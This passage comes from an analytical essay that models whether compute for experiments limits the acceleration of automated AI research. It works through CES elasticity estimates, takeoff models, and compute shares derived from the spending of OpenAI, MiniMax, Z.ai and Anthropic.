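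Kwa also concludes from the table that σ is at least 0.5, because he thinks it implausible that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast as before or spend less than 17 percent of their time coding. But this σ describes how coding substitutes for a researcher's other tasks. It doesn't directly measure whether researchers can replace experiments, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that the compute share will stay constant.

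The estimate of the uplift could be too high. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but his colleagues at METR disagree with parts of the analysis, and he lists several weaknesses himself. AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 lowers the uplift to about two in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also write a lot of code that they barely need, or write more of it because they enjoy coding.

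Kwa needed a compute share to convert a speed-up of researchers' labour into a speed-up of research. He borrowed a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research, who suggests raising the speed-up of labour to the power 0.55 and the growth of compute to the power 0.45. Under this rule, speeding up labour by a factor of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast with the same compute. Over a year in which compute triples, the growth in compute alone multiplies the speed of research by about 1.6.

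The share of 0.45 is much lower than the 0.65 to 0.88 of Kwa's February model partly because the two measure labour differently. The labour exponent of 0.55 applies to researchers' speed, while the February exponent applies to their number. Doubling everyone's speed helps more than doubling the staff, because a larger staff duplicates work and has to coordinate. The AI Futures Model assumes that a hundredfold increase in coding staff is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in speed. Under that assumption, an exponent of 0.55 on speed becomes 0.275 on headcount, and the compute share becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.275), or 0.62, just below the February range.

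Forecasters disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double. Greenblatt's rule gives 3.5 times. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its model Mythos, the guess for overall AI progress is about five times, and the figure implied by the AI Futures Model is about eight. Anthropic's statement that the uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it observed implies about 40 times.

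If the share is constant, these figures correspond to compute shares of about 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81, but a rising share could also produce them. Starting from a share of 0.45, a doubling requires an uplift of 3.8 if ρ is −0.2 and 11 if ρ is −1. A high threshold could therefore mean that compute already matters a great deal, or that it will soon matter more. Only observations at several levels of uplift could distinguish these two possibilities.

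### Davidson's case for weak complementarity

Writing for Forethought, Davidson accepts that there may be a limit to what labour can do with a fixed stock of chips, but he argues that estimates of this limit from the rest of the economy are much too low.

Davidson first questions the quality of the evidence. Economists have usually estimated ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an influx of AI researchers would change it by several factors of ten. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists like it partly for its convenient mathematics. These are equally good reasons to distrust a low ceiling and a high one, and Davidson's own numbers come from the same function.

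Another argument is that σ is higher over longer periods, as in the manufacturing estimates. Davidson cites a hypothesis from Jones to explain this. When labour suddenly becomes abundant, firms at first have too little equipment for it. Later they invent production methods that suit the new mix, and ρ moves toward zero. Human organisations may need decades for this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. This would be a strong argument if reorganising took only thought, but if laboratories have to run experiments to learn which new methods work, compute will limit how fast they can reorganise.

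Davidson also mentions a limiting case, which he thinks comes from Greenblatt. A laboratory with infinitely many AI researchers could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and it would need no other chips for experiments. So a hard ceiling cannot be right in the limit, although, as he says, nobody could run experiments this way in practice.

### How fast could research go?

The argument that does most to fix Davidson's range for ρ is about the fastest possible progress. He asks how much faster AI software would improve if a laboratory received unlimited superintelligent researchers today and no new chips. Each answer implies a value of ρ. Rearranging the formula for the ceiling gives

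ρ = ln(s₀) / ln(maximum speed-up)

If the starting share is one half, a maximum of ten times today's pace corresponds to a ρ of −0.3, and a maximum of 30 times corresponds to −0.2. Davidson finds a maximum below ten implausible and a maximum below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between 0.83 and 1.

Davidson bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what a laboratory could do with abundant labour. A laboratory with plenty of researchers could think through many candidate experiments and run only the most informative ones, often at a smaller scale. It could also take more care over each one. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports interviews with AI researchers, mentions removing subtle bugs and stopping runs early once the result is clear. These are all ways of using thought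 to save compute, so they are evidence about σ. A factory that makes washing machines has no close equivalent to running a smaller experiment, which is why Davidson expects manufacturing data to exaggerate the bottleneck.

The interviews support Davidson less than one might expect. The researchers thought that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster with abundant AI labour, though they stressed their uncertainty. If these figures were the maximum speed-ups, a starting share of one half would imply a ρ between −1 and −0.23, entirely below Davidson's range. The true maximum could be higher, since abundant labour is less than unlimited labour. But the interviews give no particular reason to rule out a maximum below ten.

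The result also depends on the starting share, which Davidson assumes is one half. If the share starts at 0.2, a maximum of 30 implies a ρ of −0.47, which is within the range that economists report for other industries. If it starts at two thirds, the same maximum implies −0.12. Davidson's judgement is about the maximum, so it constrains ρ only if the starting share is known.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports a high ceiling by considering the reverse case, a laboratory with today's compute but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should also expect one with far more and faster researchers to make much more.

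A CES function with strong complementarity lacks this symmetry. With a compute share of two thirds and a ρ of −1, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort by 75 percent, while raising it tenfold adds only 43 percent. Today's laboratories would then happen to be just at the point where extra labour stops helping much. That looks like a suspicious coincidence, but it may arise because laboratories choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and one that spends its money well will avoid having much more of either than it can use. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence against a very low ceiling on the gains from extra labour than for any particular value of ρ.

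### Smarter researchers

Estimates from other industries measure what happens when firms employ more workers. AI systems that do research could also become smarter and think faster, and Davidson argues that these improvements would run into bottlenecks less quickly than adding workers would. He cites a survey by Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a laboratory would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times.

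Eight guesses are thin evidence, but the survey's figure slightly exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 that follows from a ρ of −0.4 and a starting share of one half. If the survey is roughly right, replacing the median researcher with the best one would do more than adding infinitely many median researchers. In that case, either ρ is much closer to zero than −0.4, or greater skill contributes something that additional researchers cannot.

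Davidson treats smarter researchers as a reason to raise ρ, but this confuses the quality of labour with how easily it can substitute for compute. Consider the laboratory with 100 times the original labour, a ρ of −0.2 and a research effort of 3.1 times its initial level. Suppose its researchers become twice as good. If that is equivalent to having twice as many of them, effort rises to 3.4. If they instead learn twice as much from every experiment, effort rises to 6.1. The value of ρ is the same in both cases, so the argument from smarter researchers can succeed even if labour and compute are strong complements.

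Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also notes that automation could speed up research by making each AI researcher more intelligent, as well as by adding more of them.

Better algorithms could also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that the number of experiments grows even if the number of chips does not. Progress may also come from several sources, such as better training data or better software around an existing model, and a laboratory could favour those that need few large experiments. This would raise σ, as shifts between factories do in manufacturing. This second argument fails if every source of large gains needs a lot of compute, and Davidson has no data on whether that is the case.

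Davidson thinks the exact value of ρ within his preferred range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Weak complementarity delays the bottleneck, but it seems to start to matter earlier than he suggests. With a starting share of one half, ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 2.8 times as fast with a ρ of −0.2, which is a small gap. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are 32 and 10, and with 100,000 times, they are 316 and 20.

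### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model gives the quality of researchers a place of its own. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December of that year, divides cognitive labour into coding and "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. The model first combines coding labour, W, with experiment compute to get the laboratory's experiment throughput, X:

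X = [a · (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) · (W^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

It then multiplies throughput by taste, T, to get research effort:

R = T · X

The default value of ρ is about −0.155, so coding and compute are weak complements, and the authors' plausible range includes zero. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns to each input. As coding labour grows, throughput approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute, so further automation of coding raises it less and less. The height of this ceiling is very uncertain, and the authors' 90 percent interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times today's.

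Taste (T) is outside the brackets, so this ceiling does not apply to it. Doubling T doubles research effort no matter how scarce compute is. Compute's share of throughput, relative to coding, still rises toward one as coding becomes abundant. But in this model a share near one would not mean that compute alone limits progress, because better taste would let the laboratory keep learning more from the same number of experiments.

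How much this helps depends on how quickly AI taste improves. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and AI systems move up this scale and beyond it as their effective compute grows. The authors estimated the speed of that improvement from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. In 38 percent of their simulations, taste improves fast enough that progress keeps accelerating without more compute or better coding. With median parameters, taste improves too slowly for that, and each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last if nothing else improved.

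One reader objected that the model treats taste as a general ability, when researchers can only acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out. Textbooks and conversations with experts help a newcomer get started, but that knowledge becomes less useful as research moves into unfamiliar areas. If this is right, compute limits taste, because experiments require compute. The objection would be less serious if AI systems learned much more from each experiment than people do. The model's formula places taste outside the bottleneck by assumption, so it cannot resolve the objection.

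Lifland points to an omission that works in the other direction. The model leaves out the possibility, which Davidson also raises, that a laboratory with vast amounts of labour could move toward research that needs less compute. Partly for this reason, Lifland expects somewhat faster acceleration than the model predicts.

The updates of 2026 mainly concern how soon AI will automate coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines again, after adding evidence from researcher uplift and company revenue. Earlier dates weaken Kwa's argument for a constant share, because compute has less time to grow before coding labour becomes abundant. The ratio of labour to compute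 therefore changes more, and the path of the share depends more on ρ.

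## What changes when the researchers themselves run on compute

In the calculations so far, cognitive labour can grow without using any of the laboratory's chips. That is reasonable for human staff, but AI researchers run on the same kind of chips as experiments do. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes this objection to forecasts in which a laboratory turns its training compute over to AI researchers. Such a laboratory would have no compute left to train the next model, and a chip running an AI researcher cannot also run an experiment. When AI does all the research work, compute supplies both labour and experiments. Total compute then has an elasticity of one, even if labour and experiments are good substitutes.

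### Why doubling the chips doubles research effort

Let C be the total research compute of a fully automated laboratory, which divides it between experiments and AI researchers:

C = E + I and N = A · I

A is now the amount of research labour that one unit of compute supplies. Until now it has measured how cheaply a laboratory can train a model, so this step assumes that better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run at the same rate. Research effort becomes

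R = F(E, A · I)

If the laboratory doubles C and keeps the same split, it can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Under constant returns, R therefore doubles for any value of σ.

This does not make s equal to one, because a rise in A can still increase research effort while C stays the same. The growth of research effort is

g_R = g_C + (1 − s) · g_A

If s is one half, a 10 percent rise in A raises research effort by about 5 percent on the same chips. The second term disappears only if s goes to one, and whether it does depends on σ.

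A laboratory can also increase its research compute without new chips by reassigning those that serve customers. Inference Magazine guesses, very roughly, that 60 percent of compute goes to customers, 30 percent to training the next model and 10 percent to experiments. On those figures, a fully automated laboratory that gave up all its customers could raise research compute, and with it research effort, sevenfold, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

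Assuming constant returns may be too generous when the number of AI researchers grows very fast, because the researchers have to coordinate. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents, as an example of technology that lets one project use more compute at once. Epoch thinks such technology has usually kept pace with research inputs, but may matter much more if automation makes those inputs grow extremely quickly. In the law of motion, λ captures coordination losses, so doubling total compute doubles research effort but multiplies the pace of discovery by only 2^λ.

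### How a laboratory would divide its chips

The best split leaves nothing to gain from moving a chip between the two uses. A chip adds ∂R/∂E if it runs experiments and A · ∂R/∂N if it runs AI researchers, so

∂R/∂E = A · ∂R/∂N

Multiplying the left side by E/R gives s. Multiplying the right side by I/R gives labour's elasticity, 1 − s, because A · I equals N. The ratio of the two is

s/(1 − s) = E/I, and therefore s = E/C

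The fraction of research compute that goes to experiments equals the compute share. This is the earlier cost-share result, but simpler, because both inputs have the same price per chip and there are no salaries to add up. The remaining fraction, I/C, equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to A, since a 1 percent rise in A has the same effect as 1 percent more AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI capability in general. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. From older estimates of how far extra training can replace inference, they infer that one more point on the index has roughly the same effect as 15 to 30 percent more inference compute. If half of research spending went to running AI researchers, one more point would raise research effort by about 7 to 15 percent. They found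 no public data on the actual share.

To see how the split changes as AI improves, substitute N = A · I into the formula for the odds and set the odds equal to E/I:

E/I = [a/(1 − a)] · (E/(A · I))^ρ

Solving for E/I gives

E/I = [a/(1 − a)]^σ · A^(1−σ)

If σ is below one, the laboratory spends a growing fraction of its compute on experiments as its AI researchers improve. The table starts from an even split and raises A a hundredfold while holding total compute fixed. For comparison, the last two columns keep the split at 50–50.

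| σ | Best split: experiments' fraction of compute (= s) | Best split: research effort | Fixed split: s | Fixed split: research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 3.3 times | 99% | 2.0 times |
| 0.8 | 72% | 6.0 times | 76% | 5.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10.0 times | 50% | 10.0 times |
| 2 | 1% | 50.5 times | 9% | 30.3 times |

With σ at 0.5, the laboratory moves most of the chips that were running AI researchers into experiments. It keeps 9 percent of its chips for AI researchers, so labour grows 18-fold instead of a hundredfold, and experiments grow by 82 percent. Experiments are therefore less scarce relative to labour than under a fixed split, so s rises more slowly.

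Reallocation also raises the ceiling on research effort by a factor of 1/s₀. A laboratory with a fixed split can use only its original experiment compute, however good its AI researchers become, while one that reallocates can eventually use nearly all its chips for experiments. With an even initial split and σ at 0.5, the ceiling is four times the initial research effort with reallocation and twice without it.

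Most models leave this adjustment out. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* treats the compute for experiments and the compute for AI researchers as two fixed stocks. This somewhat overstates the bottleneck, although under complementarity research effort still has a ceiling even if chips can move between the two uses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) errs much further in the other direction. It assumes that research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers, which is equivalent to setting s to zero, and estimates growth of 25-fold a year, or 75-fold with improvements made after a model's initial training. If s were one half under Cobb-Douglas and experiment compute did not grow, 25 times the AI labour would raise research effort only fivefold.

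The formula for E/I does not include total compute, so buying more chips leaves that ratio unchanged. In a laboratory with human staff, buying more chips lowers compute's share if the inputs are complements.

### What an automated laboratory's compute records would reveal

An outsider could check the formula's prediction by learning how much compute a fully automated laboratory uses for experiments and how much it uses to run AI researchers. If the laboratory allocates its compute well, the fraction used for experiments gives s, and the trend in that fraction gives an indication of σ. Suppose the split starts even and A triples every year. With σ at 0.5, experiments would take 63 percent of research compute after one year and 75 percent after two. With σ at 0.8, they would take 55 and 61 percent. A falling fraction would suggest that experiments and AI researchers are substitutes.

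The trend is harder to interpret if better software also reduces the compute that an experiment needs. The trend then depends on how much faster the compute needed to run an AI researcher falls than the compute needed for an experiment. If both fall at the same rate, the split stays constant even under strong complementarity, and doubling A doubles research effort. A constant split would therefore be weak evidence that σ is one unless the laboratory also disclosed how the compute needed for a typical experiment had changed.

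Until such a laboratory exists, researchers can test one side of the trade-off by giving an AI system more time to think about the same experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) scores AI researchers by a "compute multiplier", which measures how productively they use experiment compute. It tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth version, the model could not go idle between experiments until either it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished.

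The compute multiplier rose with the amount of inference across the four settings. In the fourth, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before it had the results and listed the conditions under which it would stop a running experiment. Both practices use thinking to reduce experimentation, so the result is evidence against fixed proportions, under which extra thinking would be useless. The result doesn't distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2, because more labour raises research effort in both cases. To distinguish them, the test would also have to vary the experiment budget and compare how quickly the gains from inference and from experiments shrink.

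### Laboratories that still employ people

Today's laboratories still have human researchers, and this distorts what their use of chips reveals about s. Suppose H people work alongside AI researchers, and either can do the other's work. Labour is then N = H + A · I. The people save the laboratory H/A units of compute, the amount it would take to replace them, and the best split satisfies

s = E/(E + I + H/A)

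The fraction of compute spent on experiments, E/(E + I), must therefore be higher than s. Take a laboratory with 100 units of research compute and a constant s of one half. If replacing the staff with AI would take 100 units, the laboratory uses all its compute for experiments. Once better AI reduces the compute needed to replace them to 20 units, the laboratory uses 60 units for experiments and 40 for AI researchers. When the human contribution becomes negligible, it uses 50 for each, so experiments have fallen from 100 to 50 percent of compute while s has stayed the same.

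In a fully automated laboratory, the same fall would be evidence that labour and experiments are substitutes. During the transition, it may reflect only the replacement of people by AI. That is also the natural first explanation for the rapid growth OpenAI has reported in its internal coding inference.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends tracking this kind of data. One of its proposed metrics divides a company's compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (such as coding and research agents), and service to customers. The paper interprets a shift toward internal inference as a possible sign of growing automation, especially if internal inference grows faster than customer use, because then the company's growth can't explain the whole shift. Companies probably have the figures already, since they have to plan their chip use, but they would need to agree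 on how to classify each use. The same metric could later help estimate s, once human labour has become a small part of the total.

The formula also helps with a stronger claim from Inference Magazine. It argues that because experiments limit research output, a laboratory should run no AI researchers at all unless their ideas are better than those of its best human researcher. This is right if labour and experiments combine in fixed proportions and the staff already have more ideas than they can test. Otherwise, even AI researchers who are only as good as the average employee may be worth their chips. Running the first few raises research effort if

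A · E/H > s/(1 − s)

The left side is the number of AI researchers that the experiment compute could run, divided by the number of human researchers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough experiment compute to run 100,000 AI researchers of the same quality. It should move some chips from experiments to running AI researchers unless s is above 0.99.

### When AI can do only some of the tasks

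The previous calculation assumes that an AI researcher can replace a person at any task. Karthik Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, with AI able to do a share α of them and people doing the rest. The tasks are complements. Tadepalli calls the elasticity of substitution between them σ, but we write it as τ to distinguish it from the elasticity between labour and experiments.

Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of labour that the AI researchers supply, measured in equivalents of human researchers. If the laboratory divides both in the best way among the tasks, research effort is

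R = [α^(1/τ) · X^((τ−1)/τ) + (1 − α)^(1/τ) · L^((τ−1)/τ)]^(τ/(τ−1))

This is a CES function whose weights move from human labour to compute as AI learns more tasks. The figures below use Tadepalli's central value for τ, 0.61, and assume that AI researchers supply ten times as much labour as the human staff. When AI can do half the tasks, 1 percent more compute for AI researchers raises research effort by 0.19 percent. When it can do 90 percent of them, the increase is 0.89 percent. If AI labour grows another tenfold while AI can still do only half the tasks, the increase drops to 0.05 percent, because the tasks that still need humans limit total research effort. In this model, compute's weight rises as AI learns to do more kinds of work, but falls as AI supplies more labour for the tasks it can already do.

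Once α exceeds X/(L + X), which is 91 percent in this example, AI labour is spread so thinly across the automated tasks that the laboratory does better by moving people back to some of them. Research effort is then L + X, and teaching AI more tasks does not increase it until AI labour grows.

Tadepalli asks when AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. He assumes that the labour supplied by a chip grows as A^η and that the share of tasks left to people shrinks as A^(−μ). Progress accelerates only if both of these returns are above one:

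efficiency return = λη/β and capability return = λμ/[(1 − τ)β]

An efficiency return above one means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the AI labour that the chips supply, while a capability return above one means that it more than doubles the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. Without enough efficiency, the laboratory has a fixed population of AI researchers working on ever more tasks, and they cannot keep up as ideas become harder to find. Without enough capability, additional AI labour goes to tasks that no longer limit progress.

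His central estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It divides the growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth in staff described earlier. The efficiency figure is very uncertain, as it is a weighted average of four estimates that range from about 9 percent a year to 3.2-fold a year. The highest, which gets half the weight, measures how quickly open-weight models (those anyone can download) have reduced the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions.

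The capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli starts from METR's estimate that AI time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software. He then uses 96 tasks that METR timed people on to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. But only 15 of those tasks took longer than four hours. If he fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates about 30 percent, which would reduce the capability return to roughly 1.4.

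When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns against treating that share as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects the ranges he chose for noisy historical data. In another 37 percent of simulations, only efficiency falls short. The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

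All these figures leave out experiment compute, but Tadepalli's appendix allows a partial correction. Following earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, he considers counting experiments as a research input that makes up two thirds of spending. Inputs would then have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, which would lower the efficiency return to 0.80. He uses this faster growth only as the upper end of his range.

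Even that correction covers only the experiments behind past progress. If chips stay fixed in future and experiments keep a share of two thirds, 10 percent more research labour raises effort by only about 3 percent. The 49 percent therefore applies to a world where only research labour matters. His model also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some tasks, and he leaves the division of compute between experiments and AI researchers to future work.

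### When a whole economy runs on compute

Compute can also replace labour outside the laboratory. In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from work that people value but growth does not require. In his model, as compute becomes abundant, AI takes over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the other work to themselves.

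In the simplest case all work is a bottleneck, and output becomes proportional to

Q + Q_H

where Q is the economy's compute and Q_H is the compute it would take to do what its people do. The second term plays the same role as H/A in the laboratory. People earn the value of the compute they save, so their income stops growing with the economy while Q keeps rising. Compute's share of income tends to one and labour's to zero.

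This holds however strongly the different kinds of work complement each other, because compute can expand all of them together. The result is the economy-wide version of the total-compute elasticity of one. It does not support the view that experiments will dominate research, because Restrepo counts compute of every kind. A laboratory in such an economy could still divide its chips evenly between experiments and AI researchers.

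The limit may also be far away. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. If doing a person's work takes as much computation as a brain performs, matching the work of eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times today's compute, and compute would at first earn a tiny fraction of income even if AGI already existed. A laboratory with a few thousand researchers and a large fraction of the world's AI chips would get close to the limit much sooner.

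Restrepo then lets AI do scientific work as well. Technology grows at 1/β times the growth rate of compute, which is the steady-growth condition from the law of motion when λ equals one and compute is the only input that grows. There is no explosion because he assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. Scientific progress still raises output, but it no longer reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, so A is constant and the term (1 − s) · g_A is zero. The assumption is reasonable for the very long run, since software cannot become more efficient forever, but it leaves open what happens while A is still rising.

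## What laboratories' spending says about the share

A laboratory that minimises its costs spends on compute and labour in proportion to their elasticities, so its accounts should reveal the compute share. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Taking both figures at face value gives

s = 1,000 / (1,000 + 700) = 0.59

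But companies do not keep their accounts in the categories of a growth model, and converting the accounts to those categories changes the estimate substantially.

### OpenAI's budget in 2024

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, and to record a $1 billion accounting charge for research compute, whose cost it spreads over several years. Epoch guessed that the period was two years and doubled the charge to $2 billion, which is right only if none of the charge came from spending in 2023. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, Epoch added the two to get $5 billion for R&D compute.

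Part of this paid for the final training runs of released models, which do not count as experiments. The most expensive run was GPT-4.5's. Epoch assumed it used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. Other models bring the total to roughly $500 million, leaving $4.5 billion.

| What counts as experiment compute | Amount | Share with $0.7 billion of salaries |
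|---|---|---|
| Research compute as OpenAI charged it | $1 billion | 0.59 |
| Research compute with the charge doubled | $2 billion | 0.74 |
| All R&D compute except final training runs | $4.5 billion | 0.87 |

The $4.5 billion comes closest to experiment compute as the models define it, but probably includes too much. OpenAI also used R&D compute to generate synthetic training data, and perhaps to train models it never released. If only half of the $4.5 billion went to experiments, the share would be 0.76. An error in the cost of the final runs matters much less, since doubling that cost would lower the share only from 0.87 to 0.85.

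Salaries are a poor measure of what researchers cost. The salary bill includes people who do no research, which makes the compute share look too low. It also leaves out stock, a large part of pay at AI companies, and this makes the share look too high. If only half the salary bill went to researchers, and they received no stock, the share would be 0.93. To bring it back to 0.59 with $4.5 billion of experiment compute, researchers' total pay would have to be $3.15 billion, four and a half times the reported salary bill. That is possible at a company whose stock has risen as fast as OpenAI's.

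An earlier estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, lies between these extremes. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If the rest was all compute, the compute share was about two thirds, or slightly less after subtracting the final training runs.

### What other developers' accounts add

OpenAI's spending in 2024 might have been unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated how much computation went into each released model, converted it into chip-hours using an assumed chip efficiency, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's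 R&D compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the fraction falls to about 12 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Morrison and colleagues (2026) for similar ratios in developing OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. So the finding that final runs take a minority of R&D compute seems fairly secure. It is still unknown how the commercial laboratories divide the rest among experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models.

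Denain and Wu warn that experiments probably account for a smaller fraction of the computation than of the spending, because chips often sit idle between test runs or while researchers look for bugs. This doesn't affect a cost share, since the laboratory pays for idle chips too. They also consider whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax's high fraction for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's fraction does not. Even if followers can skip experiments, the effect on the compute share is unclear, because they can also save on researchers.

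The two Chinese companies are especially useful here because they also reported what they spent on staff. According to Epoch AI, which includes stock pay in its figures, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Subtracting the final runs leaves $110 million of experiment compute at MiniMax and $160 million at Z.ai:

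MiniMax: s = 110 / (110 + 48) = 0.70

Z.ai: s = 160 / (160 + 72) = 0.69

These estimates are better documented than the one for OpenAI, but they are less precise than their agreement suggests. The staff costs cover all employees, and if only half of that money paid for research, both shares would be 0.82. Z.ai's compute figure covers outside services but not the company's own equipment, so its share may be too low for that reason as well. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu give almost the same R&D compute spending, $141 million, but for the twelve months to September 2025 rather than nine. If twelve months is correct, nine months of compute would have cost about $106 million, and the share would be 0.63 instead of 0.70.

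### Has the share been rising?

Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This growth alone does not imply a higher compute share, because labour costs could have grown as fast. If staff grew at the 1.6-fold annual rate mentioned earlier, that would require pay per employee to rise by only about an eighth. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but this covers all uses, including serving customers.

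Anthropic's figures allow a better comparison over time. In October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the company's figures to estimate how much compute went to training, research and internal use in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the revenue and operating losses needed to compare this compute with other costs. Adding the operating loss to revenue gives total operating costs, and subtracting all compute, partner fees and marketing leaves the costs that include research staff.

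| Anthropic, billions of dollars (rounded) | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total operating costs | 3.30 | 16.98 |
| Compute for all purposes | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Partner fees and marketing | 0.12 | 3.09 |
| Remaining costs, including staff | 0.86 | 4.94 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| That compute as a fraction of itself plus remaining costs | 0.58 | 0.55 |

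The fractions in the last row only roughly estimate the compute share. The remaining costs include lawyers, offices and staff who do no research, which lowers the fractions, but the compute includes final training runs and AI systems that Anthropic runs internally, which raises them. If final runs took a tenth of the compute, excluding them would lower the fractions to 0.56 and 0.52.

If these errors stayed about the same size, the change in compute's share between the two years is more informative than its level. Research-related compute grew fivefold and the remaining costs nearly sixfold, so there is no sign that compute's share of the research budget was growing. This is evidence against a steep rise so far, but it comes from one company over one year.

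Excluding stock pay could reveal a rise in the fraction. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion and an unadjusted loss of $0.69 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.31 billion of costs, of which stock pay is usually the largest. Without these costs, the fraction for 2026 would be 0.69 instead of 0.55. No adjusted figure is available for the first half of 2025, so we can't tell whether the fraction without these costs has risen.

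The remaining costs also seem too large to be mainly salaries. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. At the rate of the first half-year, the remaining costs come to about $1.9 million a year per employee. Much of this must be stock pay or costs other than pay.

The prospectus also makes it possible to check estimates based on leaked figures. Before it appeared, Epoch AI had used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate total expenses of $9.7 billion for 2025, including $6.8 billion for compute. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives total expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute. A $1.5 billion legal settlement accounts for about half the gap in total expenses. The compute estimate was less than a tenth too low, while all other costs, even without the settlement, were about a third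 higher than estimated. The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from similar leaks, which is another reason to doubt the $700 million for salaries more than the compute figure.

### AI researchers enter the budget

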